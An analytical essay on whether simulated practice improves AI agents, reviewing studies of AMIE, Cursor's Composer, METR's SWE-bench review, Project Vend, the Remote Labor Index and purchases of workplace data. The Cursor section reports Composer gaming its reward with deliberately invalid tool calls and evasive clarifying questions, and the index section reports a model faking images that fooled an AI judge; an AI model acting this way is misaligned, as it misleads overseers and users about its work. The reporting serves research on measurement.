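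Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston from April to November 2025. Patients with an urgent appointment chatted with it by text up to five days beforehand, while a doctor watched the screen and could stop the conversation. The clinician due to see the patient then received a transcript and summary, including AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. One hundred patients completed the chat, and 98 of them attended their appointments.

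Simulation had a smaller role in this version of AMIE than in the early one. Google built it on Gemini 2.5, a general-purpose model, with no further training on medical material. The developers used trial conversations with AI-simulated patients, along with extensive feedback from clinicians, to improve AMIE's instructions and the five stages of its conversations. The study therefore can't show how much a model learns by practising on simulated patients.

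Eight weeks after each appointment, three doctors determined the final diagnosis from the patient's records, without seeing AMIE's suggestions. That diagnosis was on AMIE's list for 88 of the 98 patients and at the top of it for 55. A panel of doctors rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans against the clinicians', without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

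These results are hard to interpret because the clinicians had received AMIE's list before they saw the patient. Clinicians who had read the list said in 57 per cent of their surveys that the chat had definitely or probably affected what they did at the appointment. For 52 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on a clinician's judgement, which AMIE's list may have influenced. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher for these patients than for the 46 whose diagnosis a test confirmed. The difference could be due to the list's influence or to these patients having illnesses that were easier to diagnose.

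The patients were also a selected group. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent visits in those months, and the study excluded people who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint, didn't speak English as their main language or had only a phone to chat on. Two patients passed the screening but wanted to discuss something other than the complaint on their booking, so the researchers excluded them. Simulated patients generated from booking records would not include people like these two.

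The supervising doctors never had to stop a chat, but they stepped in with a comment three times, once to correct AMIE when it told a patient that the date of a past operation was in the future. Patients mostly rated the conversations favourably, but less favourably than the doctors who read the transcripts afterwards did, so a professional's opinion of a conversation is an imperfect guide to the patient's.

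AMIE seems to have kept its diagnostic ability when it moved from actors to real patients, at least under close supervision. Its treatment plans fell short on practicality and cost, perhaps because a workable plan depends on local facts that a model can't infer from a patient's symptoms, such as which tests a clinic can arrange quickly. Whether AMIE improved anyone's care is unknown, because the study had no comparison group of patients who went to their appointments without a chat, and AMIE's treatment plans never reached patients or clinicians. To find out what training with simulated patients contributed, the clinic would have to randomly assign people to this AMIE or to one refined only with clinicians' feedback.

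### Salesforce's simulated workplaces

Salesforce sells customer-record software and AI agents that work in it. In *The New AI Agent Training Ground*, the company argues that business agents should train at length in a detailed simulator before they do real work, as racing drivers do before they race. It starts from the example of AlphaGo, which became superhuman at Go by playing against itself, but accepts that Go is too tidy a model for business, where customers contradict themselves, systems fail and the rules depend on who is asking.

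Salesforce's evidence comes from CRMArena-Pro, a simulated test that its own researchers built. Leading general-purpose models completed 58 per cent of tasks when they had all the information at the start, and 35 per cent when they had to ask follow-up questions. Some agents tried to reveal confidential customer details to anyone who asked for them directly. The models hadn't trained in the simulator, so these results show only that it is difficult, not that practice in it helps.

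Salesforce concludes that businesses need more than a general-purpose model, but it sells the alternative it recommends and reports no customer results. It also acknowledges a "reality gap", comparing its agents to a robot arm that can pick up a rigid cup in simulation but struggles with a plastic one that bends. The company says it is still working on making practice as messy as real work, with regional speech patterns and hostile customers.

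A company using AI agents could gather the missing evidence fairly cheaply. It would randomly assign incoming enquiries to an agent trained with simulated practice or to one trained without it, then compare how many people in each group had to contact the company again about the same problem.

### Cursor's training on live users

Cursor's agent, Composer, writes and edits code at a programmer's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a way to train it on its interactions with users. Developers train coding models mainly in simulated environments, and Jackson and colleagues say this has worked very well because a computer is relatively easy to imitate. The programmer giving the instructions is much harder to imitate, and a model that plays the programmer introduces errors of its own, as the tests with human customers also showed.

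Cursor therefore releases a version of Composer, records how users respond, and converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. It adjusts the model, runs tests to check that the new version has not become worse, and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so the feedback is about the current model or a very similar one. With older feedback, training would be more likely to push a habit past the point where it helps.

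The company measured the benefit of live training with an A/B test of Composer 1.5. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and responses arrived 10.3 per cent sooner. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users or a margin of error, so outsiders can't tell how precise these figures are.

An A/B test on real work is a better design than the AMIE study's, since it can show that a change to the agent caused the improvement. But the change here was live training added to a model that had already been trained in simulation. Cursor doesn't report what the same amount of extra training in simulation would have achieved, or how live training would work for a model with no training in simulation. Such a model might be too poor for anyone to keep using.

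Composer still gamed its rewards when it was trained on real users. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the agent issued an invalid command to a tool, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on purpose when it was likely to fail, to avoid a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Without a correction, it would have edited less and less.

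Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is nevertheless harder to get away with in live training, because real users notice when their work isn't getting done, whereas a model that cheats in a simulator just gets a higher score. The clarifying questions only partly support this argument, because Cursor discovered them by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and the reward based on users' behaviour had been encouraging them.

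Cursor's measures of success are also only early signs, because a programmer may keep an edit containing a fault that nobody finds for a year. Even so, Cursor usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, far sooner than an insurer learns of an appeal. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as Composer takes on longer tasks, though each response should be more informative because the user will be judging a finished piece of work.

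Cursor still uses simulation alongside live training. Its *Introducing Composer 2.5* credits that version's improvement partly to more complex reinforcement learning environments. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano says these environments have to resemble a user's computer as closely as possible because the model can sometimes tell when it is in a fake one. A model that recognises a simulation could learn habits it uses only there, and its scores in the simulator would then overstate how well it performs for users.

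### Code that passes its tests

Some studies have compared a convenient measure of success with a more demanding one. These studies examine measurement rather than training, so they can't show whether simulated practice improves an agent. But developers often use the convenient measures as rewards, so faults in those measures matter for training too.

Wei and colleagues tested their self-play agent on SWE-bench Verified, which counts a problem as solved if the model's code passes a set of tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares test results on this benchmark with the opinions of maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, hired four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without knowing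 whether a person or a model had written them. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests.

Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 changes written by people that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these. METR treated that as the highest rate anyone could expect and divided the models' rates by it:

adjusted acceptance rate = share of the model's changes accepted ÷ 0.68

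A model with 34 per cent of its changes accepted therefore has an adjusted rate of 50 per cent. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still, on average, 24 percentage points lower than their test scores. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests. Reed cited this finding as evidence that automatic grades are unreliable even in programming.

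Some of the rejected changes worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others damaged unrelated code or didn't fix the problem. Acceptance rates also seemed to be improving about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but METR considers that result weak because it depends on which models are included.

The gap probably exaggerates how far the models were from producing usable code. Each model had one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise a change after a maintainer's comments. METR also thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, and later ones may do better. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, although they would normally require a programmer to supply tests.

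Wei and colleagues' model gained 10.4 points by practising on invented bugs. If maintainers accepted only half of the additional solutions, the gain in usable code would be about 5 points. The model would still lead the copy trained on human-written bug reports if maintainers rejected work from both at about the same rate. It might lose that lead if invented bugs taught it to pass tests while human-written reports taught the copy to write code that people want.

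Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers write tests to check one particular change, so a correct solution that works differently may fail. Such errors looked rare in METR's sample, where maintainers would have accepted a change that failed the tests for only 1 of the 27 problems they checked.

### A simulated shop and a real one

Running a shop offers a looser comparison. In Vending-Bench, which Andon Labs published in 2025, an agent manages a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock and setting prices over many months. In the first results, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with more money on average than the one person who tried the task. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs then had a newer Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month.

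The real shop lost money. Employees talked Claude into giving them discounts, and it sold some goods for less than they had cost. Customers can't haggle in Vending-Bench, where a formula sets how much they buy at each price, so the simulator left out the part of shopkeeping that caused the failure. The two shops differed in too many other ways to measure how much the simulator overstated its agents' ability, and the real shop was a single trial.

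### Work that professionals are paid to do

Two benchmarks use human judges instead of automatic tests to assess finished work. One is OpenAI's GDPval, which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy (Arora, 2025, *GDPVAL*). Judges compare the model's product, such as a report or spreadsheet, with one by an experienced professional. By December 2025, judges rated the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at least as good as the professional's in 70.9 per cent of comparisons.

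The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects took over 6,000 hours of work and are worth more than $140,000 in total. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the whole project. Human evaluators then judge whether a paying client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

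GPT-5.2 managed that in 2.5 per cent of projects. A developer could therefore describe the same model as matching professionals most of the time or almost never, depending on the benchmark. Many of the freelance projects require 3D models or edited video, which are difficult for agents to produce and check. The projects also took people a median of 11.5 hours, but length alone doesn't explain the failures, since the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that models did no worse on projects that took people longer.

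The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation that created the index with the company Scale AI, published these newer results in July 2026. It also tested whether human evaluators could be replaced by an AI judge, an agent that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. The Center set the judge's strictness so that its overall acceptance rate for four earlier models agreed with the human evaluators' rate. The Center then applied the judge to two models it hadn't used to set the strictness.

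| Model | Projects accepted by people | Projects accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models together | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models nearly correctly but accepted two to three times as much of the newer models' work as it should have. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and supply realistic pictures of it. It used an image generator to make an attractive picture that didn't come from its 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. Someone had to open the 3D file to notice this, and the Center says agents are still poor at using 3D software.

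The judge was accurate for the models whose work the Center had used to adjust it, but became inaccurate when newer models produced more convincing work. Model-written grades in simulated practice could fail in the same way. A developer who trained an agent against this judge would be rewarding fake pictures. Checking the judge once before training wouldn't catch this, because the agent learns to make such pictures during training.

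Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest on the index, at 15.8 per cent. *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, in The Decoder, gave the first figure, 16.1 per cent. That figure covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. If Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects, its rate would have been 14.6 per cent. The newer figure of 15.8 per cent would fit 38 successes in all 240 projects.

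Even this standard leaves out much of what a job involves. Brand and Burnham's *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (2026) describes the tasks in both benchmarks as well defined and relatively self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that an agent could do a whole job. An agent might write a settlement letter as well as a clerk, for example, but someone would still have to decide which claims need an investigator and deal with the homeowner who calls about the letter.

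More recent tests also gave mixed results. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff at the research organisation Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose fields in which they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, including chip design, law and finance but not insurance. The best model scored 12 per cent.

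The latest GDPval figures come from a new version that OpenAI uses internally, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor. Without the scores themselves, readers can't compare the gain with GPT-5.2's 70.9 per cent or tell how often the model matches a professional.

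### Why the newest models' scores can't settle the question

Developers use a great deal of simulated data, and their models are getting better at paid work. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold in under a year. These scores don't show how much simulated data helped, because a model's score reflects everything that went into it, and outsiders don't know how much of that was simulated.

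OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model of that name to years of research and heavy investment in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend). All three can use real material, simulated material or both, and OpenAI's public summary for GPT-5.5 left out the amounts of each. An improvement at spreadsheets could have come from training on a thousand invented companies or on methods that accountants wrote out.

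Changes in testing, rather than training, may explain part of the rise in Remote Labor Index scores since the index began. For its newest results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised the work until it was good enough or the budget ran out. The Center says this critic improves results. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models, because Fable 5's tokens cost more.

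Low scores are also weak evidence against simulation. An agent may fail to animate a video because the simulation was bad, but the failure wouldn't count against the simulator if the developer never simulated that kind of work or if the model can't yet see well enough to judge its own animation.

Publishing the share of simulated data would help, but it wouldn't show how much that data contributed. A model trained on 90 per cent simulated tasks might have learned most of what it needed from the other 10 per cent. Measuring the contribution would require training a second copy without the simulated tasks, and developers are best placed to do this because they have the data, models and computers. The AMIE and Cursor results show that clinics and users will take part in tests of real work, but both tests measured a complete system, and simulated practice was only one part of it.

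## What AI developers buy

Developers rarely publish tests of how much a particular kind of training data helped, but some of their spending is public and provides indirect evidence of what they believe. AI companies and their suppliers are paying for both simulated workplaces and records of real ones, so they seem to think neither can fully replace the other. But a purchase shows only what the buyer hoped to gain, and much of the public information comes from companies that sell data.

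### Invented workplaces

In September 2025 the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments over the following year. Barber and Denain repeat the figure in an article for Epoch AI and say these environments have become central to how the leading developers train models. The Information's report doesn't show how much Anthropic went on to spend.

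Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at AI developers and at companies that build environments. Several said a single task, including its grader, costs $200 to $2,000. At those prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, whereas the agent trained in Corecraft, Surge AI's fictional computer shop, used 1,000. Early demand was mostly for mathematics and programming tasks, but the suppliers now see rapidly growing demand for office tasks, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

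According to Kourabi and Patel (2026) in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites, at about $20,000 each, to train an agent that uses a browser. They believe Anthropic deals with more than a dozen suppliers, probably to push prices down through competition.

Some suppliers invent whole companies. The radio station WOWO reports that The Atlantic described one in December 2026. Cirrus Sleep is a fictional pillow manufacturer that Turing, a supplier to AI developers, built as a training environment. It has financial records, performance reviews, office disputes and gossip. Its invented employees have salaries and private lives, suffer from burnout and rarely take time off. Another environment contains a lawsuit over a death in an assisted-living facility, with more than 100 invented documents, including a death certificate and records from Medicaid,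 the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

Much of the money spent on invented workplaces pays for human knowledge. Suppliers hire former lawyers, bankers and consultants to design the tasks, write model answers and set the grading criteria. One researcher told Barber and Denain that it was hard to make sure these contractors weren't using language models to do the work. This concern suggests that some developers think model-written tasks are worse, since they could otherwise generate the tasks themselves. Kourabi and Patel report that developers still concentrate on data made by people, though they see promise in having models write the grading criteria.

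### Records of real work

OpenAI and its supplier Handshake AI have asked contractors to upload work from their past and current jobs, WIRED reported. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* relays that OpenAI wants both the original request and the finished product, and plans to use them to train and evaluate models. OpenAI wants the actual file, such as a spreadsheet or a set of slides, not a summary, according to the Greek news site Liberal.gr. The request and finished product give a developer the beginning and end of a task, but not the steps in between or how the work turned out.

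Internal messages can supply some of the steps, because colleagues often discuss a decision while they are making it. Forbes reported that SimpleClosure, which helps startups shut down, arranged nearly 100 sales of failed firms' data in a year. The material consists of emails, documents, source code and conversations from Slack, a workplace messaging program, according to Jacobs in *Slack chats and internal data from failed startups*. Futurism reported that the sales brought founders just over $1 million in total, so the average was probably little more than $10,000 per sale.

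Companies that are still running can sell their records too. micro1, which supplies training data, announced a plan to spend $1 billion within a year on companies' internal data and resell it to developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The recruitment firm VanHack gave micro1 its Google files, Slack messages and customer database, according to a Business Insider report relayed by Inc. Russia. micro1 also lends companies unfinished AI agents and collects feedback on their performance, which gives the agents practice on real work. The $1 billion purchase is still only a plan, and it would take two years of micro1's gross revenue, which TechCrunch put at $500 million a year, according to another Inc. Russia report. The plan therefore depends on developers buying the data.

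The largest sale with public details is of internal data from Spirit Airlines, an American carrier that shut down in May 2026. Google offered $10 million for the data in a bankruptcy auction. Smalley's (2026) *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* reports that a judge approved the sale on 17 November 2026, allowing Google to take possession of the data. Complex's *Google Just Bet $10 Million on Spirit Airlines' Data* quotes a statement from Google that the data can help it improve its products and AI models.

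The archive includes about 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages. Tom's Hardware's *Google buys Spirit Airlines data for AI training for just $10 million* adds that the archive covers revenue, pricing, audits and fraud, and includes 7.2 billion records of competitors' flights and 7.5 billion passenger transactions. The sale excludes passenger profiles. The price and transaction records are especially relevant to Reed's argument about markets because they could show how customers responded to fare changes. An agent could learn from those responses without simulated passengers, but only for fares the airline tried.

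Meta tried to record the steps of work directly. Its Model Capability Initiative captured employees' keystrokes and mouse movements because its models were still poor at ordinary actions such as choosing from a drop-down menu, according to Mathur (2026) in *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*. More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the project. Meta suspended it in June 2026, after the collected data became visible across the company, Washenko (2026) reported in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*. Two months later, the project was still suspended, and Meta hadn't explained whether it had trained any model on the recordings. Meta evidently thought the recordings were worth collecting, but outsiders can't tell whether they improved its models.

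The research firm Gartner (2026) forecasts that worldwide spending on "AI data" will rise from $826 million in 2025 to $3.1 billion in 2026 and $6.48 billion in 2027. The forecast doesn't separate real data from simulated data, so it can't show whether one is displacing the other. It may also leave out much of the work that experts do for developers. TechCrunch's figures for three suppliers, Mercor, Handshake and micro1, add up to more than $3.5 billion a year in gross revenue, which is above Gartner's total for 2026.

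### Turning a real company into an environment

Data suppliers increasingly combine real records with simulation. Scale AI, for example, sells a set of environments called Enterprise Atlas. One of them reproduces a 51-employee mobile game studio using the studio's operating history from 2023 to 2026, according to Scale AI's *RL Environments*. Scale AI says it has "anonymized and rehydrated" this history, which apparently means it replaced identifying details with invented ones.

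A supplier preparing an insurer's records for AI developers would first remove names, addresses and account numbers. If it only blacked them out, an agent couldn't tell that the Mrs Khan who reported a burst pipe was the same person who had called twice about her kitchen. The supplier therefore has to give her the same invented name in the claim form, the emails and the payment system. HotHardware's *Google Scavenges The Corpse Of Spirit Airlines To Train AI* describes such a requirement in the airline sale, where the links between particular emails, technical support tickets and code changes must remain after the data is anonymised.

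The supplier also has to keep the details consistent after changing them. If it moves the date of the leak by three weeks, it has to move the plumber's visit as well, or the file will wrongly suggest fraud.

In one arrangement, micro1 freezes a company's data at a certain date and supplies it as a simulation. For the insurer, the agent might start work on the morning of 3 March, with every earlier claim, email and unfinished task in place. The supplier can reset the simulation to that morning before each attempt, which isn't possible with a live business. It could also hold back the records from after that date and use them to help grade the agent.

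The archive may contain Mrs Khan's reply to the clerk's offer of £9,200, but if the agent offers £11,000, a simulator has to generate her reply. The environment then has a real starting state, which the Qwen team's simulator also needed, but the consequences of the agent's actions are partly simulated.

Someone still has to write tasks and graders, and much of the raw material may be unusable. Kourabi and Patel describe a pipeline that turned 450,000 proposed changes to public software into 21,336 usable programming tasks, a yield of less than 5 per cent. The pipeline could check each task by running tests. Emails and meeting notes don't come with tests, so turning them into graded tasks will probably take more human work.

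Scale AI also sells reconstructions of an accounting firm, a mortgage broker and a logistics company. These closely imitate real businesses, but Scale AI doesn't claim that they contain any one firm's actual history. It reports that training improved a Qwen model's score by 13 percentage points on Tool Decathlon and by 3 on another benchmark. It lists these gains under the reconstructions, not the game studio, and doesn't compare them with gains from other kinds of practice, so they can't show what real history adds. A direct test would be to train one copy of the model in the game studio and another in an invented studio, with the same number of tasks.

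### Other reasons to buy real records

The simplest explanation for these sales is that real records contain useful things that simulations lack. Ali Ansari, who runs micro1, told Forbes that model companies have realised they need the "noise" of real workplaces to test models accurately. This fits Lee's point about what simulator builders leave out. However, Ansari's company sells this kind of data, and he was talking about testing models rather than training them.

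A developer that uses real records only as tests would need just a few hundred real cases, and could still do nearly all its training in simulation. The Spirit archive is far larger, but its size is weak evidence of how much real data Google needs, because the airline sold the archive in bulk. Google may use a small part of it for testing, or as seed data for generating simulated airlines.

Competition could also explain some purchases, since a developer might buy an archive mainly to keep it from a rival, or to avoid being the only one without such data. Mercor bid $7.5 million for the Spirit data, and micro1 made a late offer of $12.5 million, according to Báo Mới's *Chàng trai Mỹ gốc Iran sở hữu startup AI 4 tỷ USD*, a Vietnamese account of a Forbes report. Both companies supply AI developers, so their bids reflect what they expected developers to pay.

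These sums are also small for the buyers. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computation for research and development in 2026. Ten million dollars is about 0.05 per cent of that. A company with such a budget could sensibly buy an airline's records even if they had only a modest chance of helping.

Spending figures also leave out data that developers don't have to buy. Google runs its own email, document and spreadsheet services, and Kourabi and Patel argue that its product managers can see how hundreds of millions of people use them. Internal politics may limit how far Google trains on that behaviour, however. Cursor already trains on its users' reactions. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers were building more environments themselves. A comparison of purchases could therefore understate the use of both real and simulated data, and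 outsiders can't tell which it understates more.

### Limits on supply

Developers may also buy simulations because they can't get real records. Few care homes could sell the medical records and private correspondence involved in a lawsuit, so a developer that wants an agent to practise on such a case needs an invented one. Buying it doesn't mean that the developer thinks simulated records are as good as real ones.

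Even when a sale goes ahead, privacy protections can remove useful information. The flight attendants' union dropped its objection to the Spirit sale after Google agreed to exclude medical data, drug test results, and safety and disciplinary records, among other things. Safety and disciplinary records contain some of the clearest evidence of work that went wrong, which an agent would need in order to learn from mistakes.

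It is sometimes unclear whether sellers own the data they offer. Nick Heiner, who works on training environments at Surge AI, was offered a large company's code for millions of dollars and concluded that the sellers had no right to it, according to IBTimes UK's *Companies Are Selling Employees' Private Slack Messages and Emails to Train AI*. Small (2026) reports in *Don't Delete Your Old Slack* that, according to Ansari, about 200 businesses a day sign up to explore selling their data, but smaller ones rarely produce enough to qualify. Ansari also admits that removing identities isn't foolproof.

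### Prices if simulation were a full substitute

If simulated tasks taught an agent as much as real ones, a developer would have no reason to pay more for real training data than for simulated data. SynthAgent's 15,096 invented tasks cost about 2.5 cents each to generate, at the illustrative price used earlier. Real records would be worth about that much for training, plus whatever a developer would pay for a small test set. Exclusive rights would be worth very little, because a rival could generate equivalent data.

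Actual prices are far above that level.

| What a developer or supplier buys | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task with a grader | $200 to $2,000 |
| Records of a failed startup | $10,000 to $100,000 |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Records of a mid-sized company | $100,000 to $2 million |
| Detailed copy of a complex program such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Spirit Airlines' internal data | $10 million |

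A detailed simulation of Slack costs at least three times as much as a failed startup's archive, which may include years of real Slack messages. Engineers have to build the simulation, whereas the startup's founders already have the messages and will otherwise get nothing for them. The higher price therefore doesn't mean that the simulation teaches an agent more. Buyers expect to gain at least what they pay, but when many people are willing to sell, the price can be much lower than the data's value.

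Exclusive environments and tasks cost four to five times as much as those a supplier can sell to several developers. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that if their rivals could easily make their own. This premium is for simulated workplaces, so it suggests that good simulations are also scarce, but it doesn't show that real records are better.

Developers could pay high prices for real data even if simulated data is nearly as good, because they spend so much on computation that a small improvement in the data can justify the price. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that computation costs $2,400 per task, assuming that a model makes 64 attempts at each task, each attempt uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, and a developer reuses the task in five training runs. Mechanize sells carefully built tasks, so it benefits from the conclusion that cheap ones waste computation,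 but the reasoning is sound if the assumptions are roughly right.

The transfer effectiveness ratio turns this into a limit on what a real task is worth. Suppose computation costs the same for real and simulated tasks. Then:

highest worthwhile price of a real task = (computation per task + price of a simulated task) ÷ ratio − computation per task

| Real tasks saved by each added simulated task | Highest worthwhile price of a real task |
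|---|---|
| 1 | $0.03 |
| 0.9 | $267 |
| 0.5 | $2,400 |
| 0.1 | $21,600 |

If a simulated task is only 10 per cent less useful than a real one, a developer could therefore justify paying up to $267 for the real one, because using the real one avoids wasted computation. At that price, Google would recover its $10 million if it could make about 37,500 good tasks from Spirit's archive, or one from every 16,000 messages, not counting the cost of preparing them. The purchase is reasonable even if Google thinks simulated data is almost as good as real data.

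Other purchases could mean that developers expect less from simulation. Scale AI lists just over 76 scenarios for the game studio. If a developer paid $100,000 for a startup's records and got 76 tasks from them, each would cost about $1,300. Paying that much for training alone would make sense only if an added simulated task replaced less than about two-thirds of a real one. But a supplier can often write more tasks for the same company, which would lower the cost of each. Without knowing how many usable tasks buyers get from an archive, nobody can tell from its price how much of a real task they expect a simulated one to replace.

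Changes in price could be more informative. If simulation became a better substitute, developers should pay less for common records, such as invoices and routine emails, while still competing for records of rare events and for new tests. William Almeida, micro1's revenue chief, tells companies that early sellers earn a premium that later ones won't get, though he has an obvious reason to want companies to sign quickly. Falling prices would fit with better simulation, but they could also come from a growing number of sellers.
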